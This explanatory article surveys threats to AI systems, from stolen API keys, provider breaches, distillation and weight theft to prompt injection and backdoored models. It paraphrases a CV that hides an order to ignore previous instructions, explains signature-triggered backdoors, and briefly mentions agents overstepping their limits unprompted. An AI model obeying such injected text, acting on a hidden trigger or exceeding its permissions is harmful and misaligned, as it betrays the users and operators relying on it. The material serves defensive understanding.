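# Cybersecurity threats to AI systems: attacks, accidents and outages

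## What counts as an attack, an accident or an outage in an AI system?

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, data, hardware, accounts and tools through which people use it. The system can fail because the model is flawed, for example when it gets a fact wrong, carries a bias from its training data or handles an unfamiliar case badly. The system can also fail while the model works as well as before, such as when a thief copies the model, an outsider plants misleading text where the model will read it, an engineer releases a broken update or the data centre loses power.

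Most of the vocabulary for attacks, accidents and outages in AI systems comes, with a few adjustments, from two older branches of engineering. Computer security deals with people who want to steal from a system, tamper with it or stop it. Dependability deals with whether a system keeps delivering correct service despite bugs, human mistakes and broken parts.

### The path of a request

The core of a chatbot service is a file of weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training has set. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The file does nothing until other software loads it and passes it text. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a deployed model as one software component connected to sensors, data storage and the rest of a larger system.

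When a user signs in and types a question, it first reaches a gateway, the service's public entrance, which must identify the user. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) describes a system in which each request carries a token, a long secret string used in place of a password. The gateway checks the token against an encrypted copy in a database, looks up which machines are running the requested model, and forwards the question to one of them.

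Large services put a load balancer behind the gateway. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the one in a Microsoft service, which checks the health of the machines, directs traffic according to spare capacity and groups requests into batches. The request then goes to the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and computes the answer. The engine runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once, and keeps a temporary cache of intermediate results. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a model is too big for one GPU, a single request crosses several. The paper's test service ran on eight virtual machines leased from a public cloud provider, so it also depended on that company's hardware, network and staff.

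Many AI systems add other material to a user's question before passing it to the model, such as standing instructions from the developer, earlier chats, and relevant documents or web pages. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a person who can edit a document can try to give the model orders. An agent, which is a system whose model acts through tools such as a mail account or a database, also holds the credentials for those tools.

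Each part offers something to steal, alter or stop:

| Part | What a thief could take | What an intruder or a mistake could change | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Chats, paid access | Saved instructions and settings | One user loses access |
| Gateway and authentication | Access tokens | Rules on who may use which model | Nobody gets in, though the model still runs |
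| Load balancer | Little beyond traffic patterns | Routing, so that requests reach the wrong machines | Requests queue up or fail |
| Inference engine and GPUs | Text in memory during processing | Engine code, settings for generating text | Answers slow down or cease |
| Weights | The model itself | Every later answer | The engine has nothing to load |
| Stored chats | Private and commercial secrets | The history that the model reads back | Users lose their history, but may still get answers |
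| Tools and credentials | Keys to mail, files and databases | Actions in other systems | The assistant can answer but not act |
| Cloud provider | Potentially anything on its machines | Machines, storage and network settings | Every service without a substitute elsewhere goes down |

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers group these losses under three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody improperly alters or misdirects the system, and availability means that it works when people need it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) gives these properties similar meanings in law. It defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability as "timely and reliable access", so an answer that comes too late to use counts as a loss of availability.

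Engineers can put a number on availability. The usual formula, which Scheinert and colleagues give, is

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair. A service that runs for 720 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair is available 99.86% of the time. If repair takes four hours, the figure drops to 99.45%. The cause of the failure does not enter into the calculation.

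The other two properties, confidentiality and integrity, need some adjustment for AI. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers on attacks against machine learning tend to write "privacy" where security engineers write "confidentiality", and that these researchers use "privacy" for stolen model weights as well as personal data. Integrity needs more adjustment. A breach of integrity in an ordinary database means that somebody changed a record, but an attacker can manipulate a model without changing any stored number, by feeding it a doctored image or a web page with a hidden command. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots), therefore says that integrity also requires that injected content gain no authority over the agent's actions.

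### From fault to failure

The three properties describe what an organisation can lose. Engineers describe how the loss happens using the scheme in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

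Suppose that a defective disk damages a file of weights. The damaged file is a dormant fault, because the engine already has a good copy in memory. When the engine restarts some days later and loads the file, the GPU's memory holds wrong numbers, which is an error. The service fails when the first user receives gibberish. If a health check instead detects the bad machine and the load balancer sends the user's question elsewhere, there is a fault and an error but no failure that any user could notice.

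Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of one system as an external fault for any other system that relies on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this rule to agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. When a tool server crashes, the company that runs it has a failure to investigate, while the agent that called it faces an external fault that the agent's designers should have expected. What counts as "the fault" thus depends on which system is under study and how far back an investigator traces the causes. An investigator might, for example, trace a defective disk back to a purchasing decision.

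The 2004 paper sorts faults by eight criteria and identifies 31 likely combinations. For AI systems, the two most important criteria are whether the fault comes from inside or outside the system and whether someone introduced it to do harm. A power cut is external and a programming mistake is internal, but neither is malicious. A flood of requests meant to overwhelm a service is external and malicious. Hidden behaviour that a hostile supplier built into a model before delivery is also malicious, but it is internal by the time a customer runs the model.

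Avižienis and colleagues argue that an external fault can do damage only if the system already contains an internal fault that lets it in, which they call a vulnerability. For example, a criminal's attempt to guess a password is an external fault, and it can exploit an internal one if the login page allows unlimited guesses. The page's developer probably meant no harm. Most successful attacks therefore involve an honest mistake, which still needs fixing after the attacker is caught.

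### Four terms

An attack is a deliberate attempt, successful or not, by an adversary to steal from, alter, misdirect or disable an AI system. NIST's glossary entry *attack* collects four definitions from different official documents, one of which covers only threats that materialise. The other three define an attack by what the attacker is trying to do, which is more useful to a defender because a blocked intrusion is still evidence that somebody wants to get in. Avižienis and colleagues equate an attack with a malicious external fault, which is slightly too narrow for AI because it leaves out the hostile supplier.

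An accident is unintended harm or exposure that results from how people build, configure, release or operate a system. The action that causes it may be deliberate, as when an engineer skips a test to meet a deadline and the system later breaks down. Avižienis and colleagues call such choices deliberate, nonmalicious faults, and note that people often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong. They treat harm from incompetence separately, and there a court or a board of inquiry may have to decide whether "accident" is the right word.

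Internal technical risk is the risk of harm from the model's own behaviour or limits, with no attacker and no operating fault. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in freezing weather because its training data contain none. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists subtler cases, such as reasoning that drifts off course over many steps, as well as regressions after updates, which are closer to accidents because somebody decided to release the update. Control incidents are also hard to classify. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint guide by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses the term for cases in which an agent oversteps its limits although neither its operator nor an adversary directed it to.

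An outage is a period in which a service is unavailable or too degraded to use, whatever the cause. In the 2004 paper, the term is broader and covers any period of incorrect service, so a chatbot that gave confident but nonsensical answers all afternoon would count as having an outage. Everyday usage separates wrong answers from missing ones, which is useful because wrong answers are easier to overlook.

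Attacks, accidents and flaws within a model are causes, while an outage is an effect. An outage can happen because an attacker floods a service, an engineer enters a bad setting, or a GPU wears out with nobody really at fault. Not every attack or accident causes an outage. A thief who copies a model's weights, for example, would prefer the service to keep running normally. Adding up attacks, accidents and outages will therefore count some events twice.

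### One wrong dose, four causes

A hypothetical hospital has an assistant that suggests drug doses. A doctor asks about a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The hospital's guideline is 10 milligrams per kilogram, so the correct dose is 200 milligrams. The assistant looks up the guideline and the child's record, passes both to the model, and displays 440 milligrams.

The model may have made the mistake by itself. In that case, it had the correct guideline and the patient's correct weight, but it unnecessarily converted the weight to pounds and multiplied 44 by 10. Restoring the system from a backup would bring back the same model, with the same tendency to make this mistake. The hospital needs to measure how often this happens and stop using the model for arithmetic, or at least have ordinary software reject doses above a limit. The developer may have to retrain the model.

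Alternatively, an intruder may have poisoned the document by using a stolen staff password to change the guideline from 10 milligrams per kilogram to 22. In that case the model multiplied correctly, and retraining it would waste money. The hospital should save the altered page and its editing history as evidence before correcting it, shut the stolen account, and search for other changes, because the intruder may have altered other guidelines and may come back.

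A faulty release could produce the same figure if last night's update read weights from a field that holds pounds and labelled them kilograms. Because the update caused the error, the hospital has no intruder to look for. It should return to yesterday's version, which may take minutes, and then trace every patient for whom the assistant suggested a dose in between. It should also add a test with a known weight and a known answer to the checks before each release.

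In the last version, the patient database has failed. The assistant's software received no weight and filled the gap with 44 kilograms, a value left over from testing. In the terms of the 2004 paper, the database's failure is an external fault for the assistant, the invented weight is an error, and the 440 on the screen is a failure. If a pharmacist stops the prescription, the hospital as a whole has not failed. Engineers have to restore the database or switch to a copy, but neither repair removes the leftover value, a dormant fault of the hospital's own that could cause another error at the next interruption.

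All four can also result in no answer. The model may refuse the question, a planted instruction may give it an endless task, the update may crash the software, or the assistant may wait for the database until it times out. The remedies again differ. Extra computing capacity, one of the measures Ranganathan and colleagues record, helps when too many doctors ask at once, but it only delays the failure if an attacker can easily send more requests.

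In every version, the staff should first stop relying on the assistant for doses and check the patients who may have received a wrong one. They can do this before anyone knows the cause, as long as they know something is wrong. They would notice a blank screen, but the figure of 440 looks like any correct answer. Avižienis and colleagues would call it an unsignaled failure. The designers could make the assistant give no dose whenever a patient's weight is missing, which would turn some wrong doses into outages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* observes that stopping can preserve safety while it blocks the task. Stopping works well on a ward with a printed dosing table and a pharmacist on call, but less well where the hospital no longer has them.

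## Why are AI systems worth attacking?

An attacker could use or sell an AI system's keys and passwords, its users' private text, its computing time on expensive chips, an agent's access to other software, or the model itself. A criminal can turn some of these into money within hours. The model may be worth far more, but mostly to a rival company or a government, and it is harder to steal and use.

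### The attacker's sum

An attack pays, on average, when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success to the attacker, and C is the cost of trying, including tools, labour and the risk of prison. V need not match the victim's loss, and it need not be money. Smith and Ingram describe attackers who want to slow an AI system down, flood it with false alarms or make it less accurate. A saboteur of this kind takes nothing away and measures V by the damage.

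If software can attack a million targets at almost no cost, the attacks can be worthwhile even when p, the chance that each one succeeds, is tiny. Low-value targets can therefore attract more attacks than valuable ones. A defender can work on any of the three terms, and the cheapest remedy is often to keep less of value in the system.

### Computing time

Programs usually reach a commercial model through an application programming interface (API). They identify themselves with an API key, a secret string tied to a customer's account, and the provider bills that account for each use. Anyone who copies the key can run the model at the customer's expense, which researchers call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases handled by Google's incident responders in which single incidents led to fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day.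 At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), thieves find keys through phishing, leaked source code, badly configured cloud machines and code that websites send to visitors' browsers.

Stolen AI access is resold at advertised prices. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports months of research by the identity company Okta, and Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers a marketplace called silver.inc. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracks the prices of relays, services that pass a customer's requests to a model provider. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) and eSentire's *hackers are celebrating holidays big this year*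 both report flat monthly fees.

| Offer | Price | Where the access comes from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| silver.inc | 40–60% below the official price | Hijacked access | Techzine |
| Underground sellers | Sometimes 70–90% below | Hijacked accounts and fake sign-ups | Kirk |
| Cheapest relay tracked | 97.8% below (median) | Accounts bought from specialised merchants | Lenhard |
| Jet Night, "unlimited" plan | About $60 a month | Stolen keys, Google believes | David |
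| Shared ChatGPT Plus account | From $6.99 a month | An account that its owner goes on using | eSentire |

Some of the deepest discounts don't involve a stolen key. Kirk describes a service called Poison Claude, which collected the $100 welcome credits that Amazon's cloud gives to new accounts and sold the access they bought to nearly 900 active users. In this case, Amazon bears the loss.

Buyers have reasons besides saving money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that providers refuse to serve some regions, including China, and set their prices for companies, at levels many students and individual researchers cannot afford. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network of resellers who illegally supply China with access to leading American models. Buyers cannot be sure what they are getting. *What the Middleman Delivers*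 (2026) reports two rounds of tests, 11 to 18 days apart, that checked relays for altered answers, ignored limits on tools and inflated bills. Six services were flagged in both rounds.

Kirk's figures are detailed enough to work the attacker's sum for an API key. In August 2026 Okta examined data that malicious software had collected from 5,871 infected computers and that someone had then released on the messaging service Telegram. Among the data were dozens of working API keys. "Dozens" means at least 24, or one key for every 245 machines, so p is about 0.4%. For V, take the software architect whose AI provider billed him $25,000 in April for usage he had never authorised. A thief who resells that usage at 90% off earns $2,500. The expected return is therefore

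0.004 × $2,500 ≈ $10 per infected machine.

The data were already on Telegram, so C is little more than the cost of running a program to find and test the keys, probably a few cents per machine. The estimated return is generous, because many keys would not support $25,000 of use before the owner noticed, and some may not give access to an AI service. But if only one of the 24 keys paid off, the return would still be about 40 cents per machine. This figure also excludes the thousands of valid session tokens in the same data, which keep users logged in and let a thief who replays one bypass the password and any second login check.

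If every customer capped spending at $500 per key, the resale value would drop to $50 and the expected return to 20 cents per machine. Kirk recommends such caps, along with tying each key to a known range of internet addresses, which lowers p rather than the resale value. Without a cap, the architect loses ten times what the thief earns, so he has reason to spend a good deal more on protecting the key than a thief would spend on getting it.

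Some thieves use the access themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums uses stolen keys. Its users save the full official price of AI access, and the scans help them find more victims. An investigator who traces the activity through the AI provider finds the key's owner instead of the attacker.

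### Stored credentials

A company that runs AI software for thousands of customers usually stores keys for many of them, so a single break-in can give an attacker hundreds of keys. Developers often keep these keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts.

In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine AI developer platform companies that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and three more in early November. The causes varied, and included stolen credentials, an outside supplier and an old system that was still running. But all the public reports described intruders searching for environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models.

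Read and McCarthy, who work for the cloud security company Wiz, were able to track two of the stolen keys. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request. A request for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but one for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, succeeded. For days afterwards, a small program made between 14 and 120 calls a day, apparently just to check that the keys were still valid. On the fourth day one key came into heavy use, with about 800,000 calls over the next thirty hours, or more than seven a second. About 90% of them succeeded. The owner could have cancelled the key at little cost before the heavy use began, but only if somebody was watching for requests from unfamiliar addresses.

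The environment variables held other things of value besides AI access. One person alleged on social media that thieves had used keys stored at the hosting company Railway to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. Another victim, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its breach.

Attackers' costs are also falling. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs that a swarm of AI agents had attacked them, and *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes "explosive growth" in successful attacks of this type within three weeks of November. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, so its wording may be exaggerated, but the count of disclosed breaches does not depend on that wording.

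### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI is an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access to them. It has more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On 6 October 2026 it discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reconstructs the events from the companies' notices. The intruder had reached environment variables, including API keys, in evaluation jobs, which customers use to test their models. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the internal credentials.

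The other breach began on 23 October, when someone attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, the intruder used that access to reach the machines and run a program on them. Fireworks attributes the early October breach to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models.

According to Fireworks AI's update of 9 November, the intruders reached data that included billing records and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Press accounts differ on which breach exposed the weights. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, dates the exposure to early October, while KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) dates it to 24 October. The Bloomberg report also cites a person familiar with the matter who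 said the later breach involved tens of thousands of files.

Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, had used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort customers' chats by topic for a feature called Insights. It learned of the breach on 2 November and cut its connections to Fireworks. On 8 November Fireworks confirmed that more data had been exposed, and Notion found transcripts of its users' conversations with its AI assistant in that data. Notion says that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and stresses that the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. However, an unlabelled transcript can still expose sensitive information if the user typed in a colleague's name or a client's plans. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion later found the breach had also exposed API keys for other companies' services.

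According to KIberblick, Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to retain no data. Notion then wrote that "during our investigation we learned that data was retained". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks maintains its inference service keeps nothing by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. The two statements may refer to different parts of the service, since the exposed transcripts came from the sorting of chats for Insights. The distinction hardly matters to Notion's customers, who had dealt only with Notion. Notion switched off Insights and stopped running open models through Fireworks.

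Two more customers reported worse consequences. Uber's notice says an intruder used the supplier's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from storage Uber had set up for the supplier, without setting off an alarm. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored logs of its coding agents. The logs contained further credentials, which someone used to place a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. David cautions that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

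### Prompts and training data

Customers type secrets into prompts, such as passwords, unpublished accounts, medical details and source code. A thief can use the passwords at once and sell the rest. Prompts and their answers can also be used to train other models. Training data can be valuable for the same reasons, and a thief can sometimes recover it without stealing the files. Smith and Ingram recount how researchers reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model trained on photographs of those people.

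Prompt theft is hard to notice because the owner still has the original. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos tested for it. Between July and November 2026, Dragos researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services and hid a unique web link or credential in each. If anyone later opened the link or tried the credential, the researchers knew which prompt had been read and which service they had sent it to.

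The bait exposed intruders inside three inference providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew it had been breached until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the thief took every one of a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud. Dragos had planted them during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request to one provider. Some of the stolen requests had never reached a model because the provider had rejected them, so the thief must have been copying traffic as it entered the service. In some cases, the thief was trying the keys within hours, searching the accounts for more secrets and attempting to create new keys for AI models.

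Many of the requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which means the provider should not store the prompt. The flag does not stop an attacker from copying the prompt as it arrives.

OpenRouter, a gateway that distributes its customers' requests among many inference providers, responded on 22 November. It dropped the three providers, removed 125 endpoints (addresses at which providers offer a model) from its Zero Data Retention list and notified customers who might be affected. OpenRouter itself had not been breached, but real customers' requests had been sent alongside the bait, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those too.

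Dragos also caught people who didn't need to break in. Sellers on a marketplace for AI computing offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and read the prompts they received. One of them, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the hidden links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those that asked for no data collection or retention. Depending on the contract, this could be theft or a broken promise.

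The method detects only readers who act on the bait. It would miss a rival who saved the prompts for training, or a spy who read them but didn't use the keys. Three is therefore a lower limit on the number of compromised providers among the services that Dragos tested.

### The permissions of agents

Controlling an AI agent can be more useful to an attacker than stealing the keys it holds. The agent already has permission to read mail, change files or run code, and its owner expects it to do so. An attacker who gains control of it can act in those systems without stealing a password, and the actions will appear in the logs as those of an authorised program.

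Criminals have started to look for such openings. Alongside the silver.inc business, Techzine describes a separate campaign that searched the internet for exposed MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach their tools. Through one exposed server, an attacker can reach source code, customer databases and the command line of a company's machines. An agent's value to an attacker depends almost entirely on what its owner lets it do. Someone who hijacks a model that can only answer questions gets little more than free computing, but if the model has write access to a payroll system, they could use it to steal the payroll.

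### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Engineers call this distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most commercial providers forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing products.

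In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy legitimate customer could produce the average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so the pattern shows up mainly across many accounts. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies from its own records, and it competes with all three. Still, the counts give an idea of how much effort a copier might think worthwhile.

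Distillation has since become a suspected motive for ordinary break-ins. Two of the companies attacked in October 2026, OpenCode and CommandCode, blamed attempts at distillation for their incidents, according to Read and McCarthy. Copying a model this way takes millions of answers, and providers close accounts used to request too many. Stolen keys give the copier access to more accounts, which belong to legitimate customers. Resellers with paying customers could produce the same traffic, and the requests alone may not be enough to tell the two apart.

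Someone copying a model learns more from its reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer, than from the answer alone, so developers often hide this text. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Researchers at the security firm Xint used the flaw to move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Their demonstration is not evidence that anyone has used the flaw to build a rival model.

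A distilled model is an imitation of the original, and it tends to do well on the types of question that the copier asked but less well on others. The copier also has to pay to train it. Someone who copies the weights avoids both problems because they have the original model.

### Model weights

A thief who steals a model's weights mainly avoids the cost of training it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. On that trend, the largest runs of 2026 would cost somewhat over $400 million. This is a projection, because developers seldom publish their own figures.

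Stealing a model's weights also frees the thief from the developer's control. A thief who uses a stolen API key still sends every request to the developer's machines, where staff can read it, refuse it or cancel the key. Someone with the weights can run the model unobserved for as long as they like, because nobody can revoke a copied file. They can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, such as those for help with weapons.

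*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND, sorts the operations that might attempt such a theft into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It defines a matching security level for each class, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation, but not one of a higher class.

| Class | Typical attacker | Rough scale of the operation | Level needed |
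|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

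The attackers of 2026 span much of this range. The marketplace seller in France fits OC1, and the gang that Fireworks blames may belong in OC2 or OC3. Wiz has also reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, has tried to reach software companies through their suppliers. RAND set the budgets for these levels before AI agents could do much of the labour, so an operation that took ten experts in 2024 may now need fewer.

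States might take an interest in stealing model weights because the expected return could exceed the cost. If an OC4 operation costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of success, it breaks even when the weights are worth $100 million, about a quarter of the projected training cost. The one in ten figure is only an illustration, as nobody outside the developers and the intelligence agencies has good figures for the chance of success.

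Developers rarely describe their defences in RAND's terms. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard, which is closest to SL3, expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year used RAND's scale and recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but that recommendation was for future models and did not describe present defences. Neither company claimed it could keep out an OC5 operation.

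As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The incomplete weights at Fireworks came from customers' accounts, and no published report connects them with a leading developer's flagship model. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because three inference providers failed to notice intruders for months. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might too.

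### Doubts about the value of stolen weights

Sceptics reply that training cost is the wrong measure of a stolen model's value. Several companies publicly release the weights of capable models, and Fireworks built much of its business on running them. A thief therefore gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one, which shrinks as free models improve.

Running the stolen file also takes hardware. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 1,000 gigabytes. The thief would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it, and more to serve many users at once. A thief can rent the GPUs, but the rental company will then have a customer record. The thief also needs engineers who can make the model run efficiently, perhaps without the developer's own software.

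The sceptics are probably right about ordinary criminals. A stolen API key lets them use a model that the developer's engineers maintain on the developer's hardware, and usually the next model too, while the victim pays the bill. The criminals in the cases above targeted keys, and none is known to have set up a business with stolen weights.

The objection applies less to a large company or a state, which may already have the chips and engineers. Free models also don't satisfy everyone. The thieves Read and McCarthy followed could have used their stolen key for several models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but three-quarters of their successful calls went to Anthropic's closed Opus models. Because the victim was paying, this shows which models the thieves preferred, but not how much more they would have paid for them. A government that wants to run the best available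 model in secret, or study its weights for weaknesses, might value it far more than a free one.

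## How does the opacity of AI models help attackers?

A programmer can read an ordinary program's source code to find the rule it uses to approve loans. A language model has no such line of code; instead, many of its billions of weights play a small part in each answer, and nobody can work out from the weights alone how the model will respond to every possible sentence. Engineers call this property opacity. Mistakes in conventional programs can also go unnoticed for years, so the difference is one of degree, but a programmer can at least trace what a line of code does and sometimes prove that it never does anything else.

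Opacity helps attackers when they insert instructions into text that a model reads and when they hide a behaviour in the model itself. It also helps them after an attack, because the victim struggles to work out what went wrong and fix it.

### Orders hidden in data

Most software keeps commands apart from the data it works on. Where programmers neglect this, attackers can pass off data as commands, and the best-known example is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which websites query their databases. Suppose that a shop's website takes whatever name a visitor types and pastes it into a query:

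`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early, and the rest of the text becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's record.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap where the visitor's text will go. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it compares the text with the names in its table and never runs it as a command.

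Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, because a model is given text as data, such as a web page or an email, but obeys it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. In David C's example, a recruiter's software tells a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then adds the CV to the prompt. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

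The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), then calculates which token is likely to come next. A database runs commands separately from storing names, but a language model does the same calculation on every token. The developer can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but those labels are also tokens. The model's tendency to treat the labelled text as data comes from training, and no other part of the software enforces it.

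Language models lack a boundary between instructions and data because of their design, and would lack it even if engineers could read every weight. Opacity makes the problem harder to work around. A developer who trains a model to ignore orders inside documents cannot inspect the weights to confirm that it will ignore every such order, and can only test wordings that somebody has thought of. Filters that search for known phrases have the same weakness, since an attacker can rephrase an order in endless ways. David C thinks detection, training and labelling all make prompt injection harder, but there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This is an experienced engineer's forecast, and someone may yet build a language model that keeps instructions and data apart.

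The NCSC article suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program with special permissions that an outsider tricks into using them. Designers should assume that anyone whose text reaches the model could use its tools directly. The article takes one simple rule from a discussion between two developers, that a model's permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant would then be unable to make payments while reading a stranger's email. The rule is sound but makes assistants less useful, because many people want one specifically to act on their email.

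Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection as a threat to availability, integrity and privacy. In this attack, the attacker's text reaches the model through a document or another outside source. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights and very little technical skill.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has built into a model, unlike prompt injection, which works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so ordinary testing will almost certainly miss it. A three-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion sequences, and a tester trying a thousand a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

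A better method than guessing might exist, but any method would have limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company wants to secretly sell applicants instructions for changing a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan. The paper proves two theorems about whether the bank could find out.

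One theorem shows that a company can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company makes the classifier check each application for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. If the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the classifier reverses its decision. If nobody can forge such signatures, a standard assumption in cryptography, the inspector cannot feasibly find even one application on which the honest and dishonest classifiers differ. Even after seeing several doctored applications, the inspector could not make a new one.

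The other theorem covers an inspector who has everything, including the weights and the training data, but it holds only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features (an older learning method) and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Training either kind starts with drawing random numbers. The dishonest company follows the agreed procedure on the bank's own data, except that it draws numbers with a secret pattern. To tell them from ordinary random numbers, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution. For random Fourier features, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural networks, it concerns finding a hidden cluster in a large random network. A fast solution to either problem would remove the guarantee for that kind of model.

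The theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model from an untrusted supplier as clean. Neither theorem shows that someone has planted an undetectable backdoor in a chatbot, or that most backdoors are undetectable. The models in the second theorem are far simpler than language models, although Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, lists later work that extends this kind of result to pretrained image-recognition networks.

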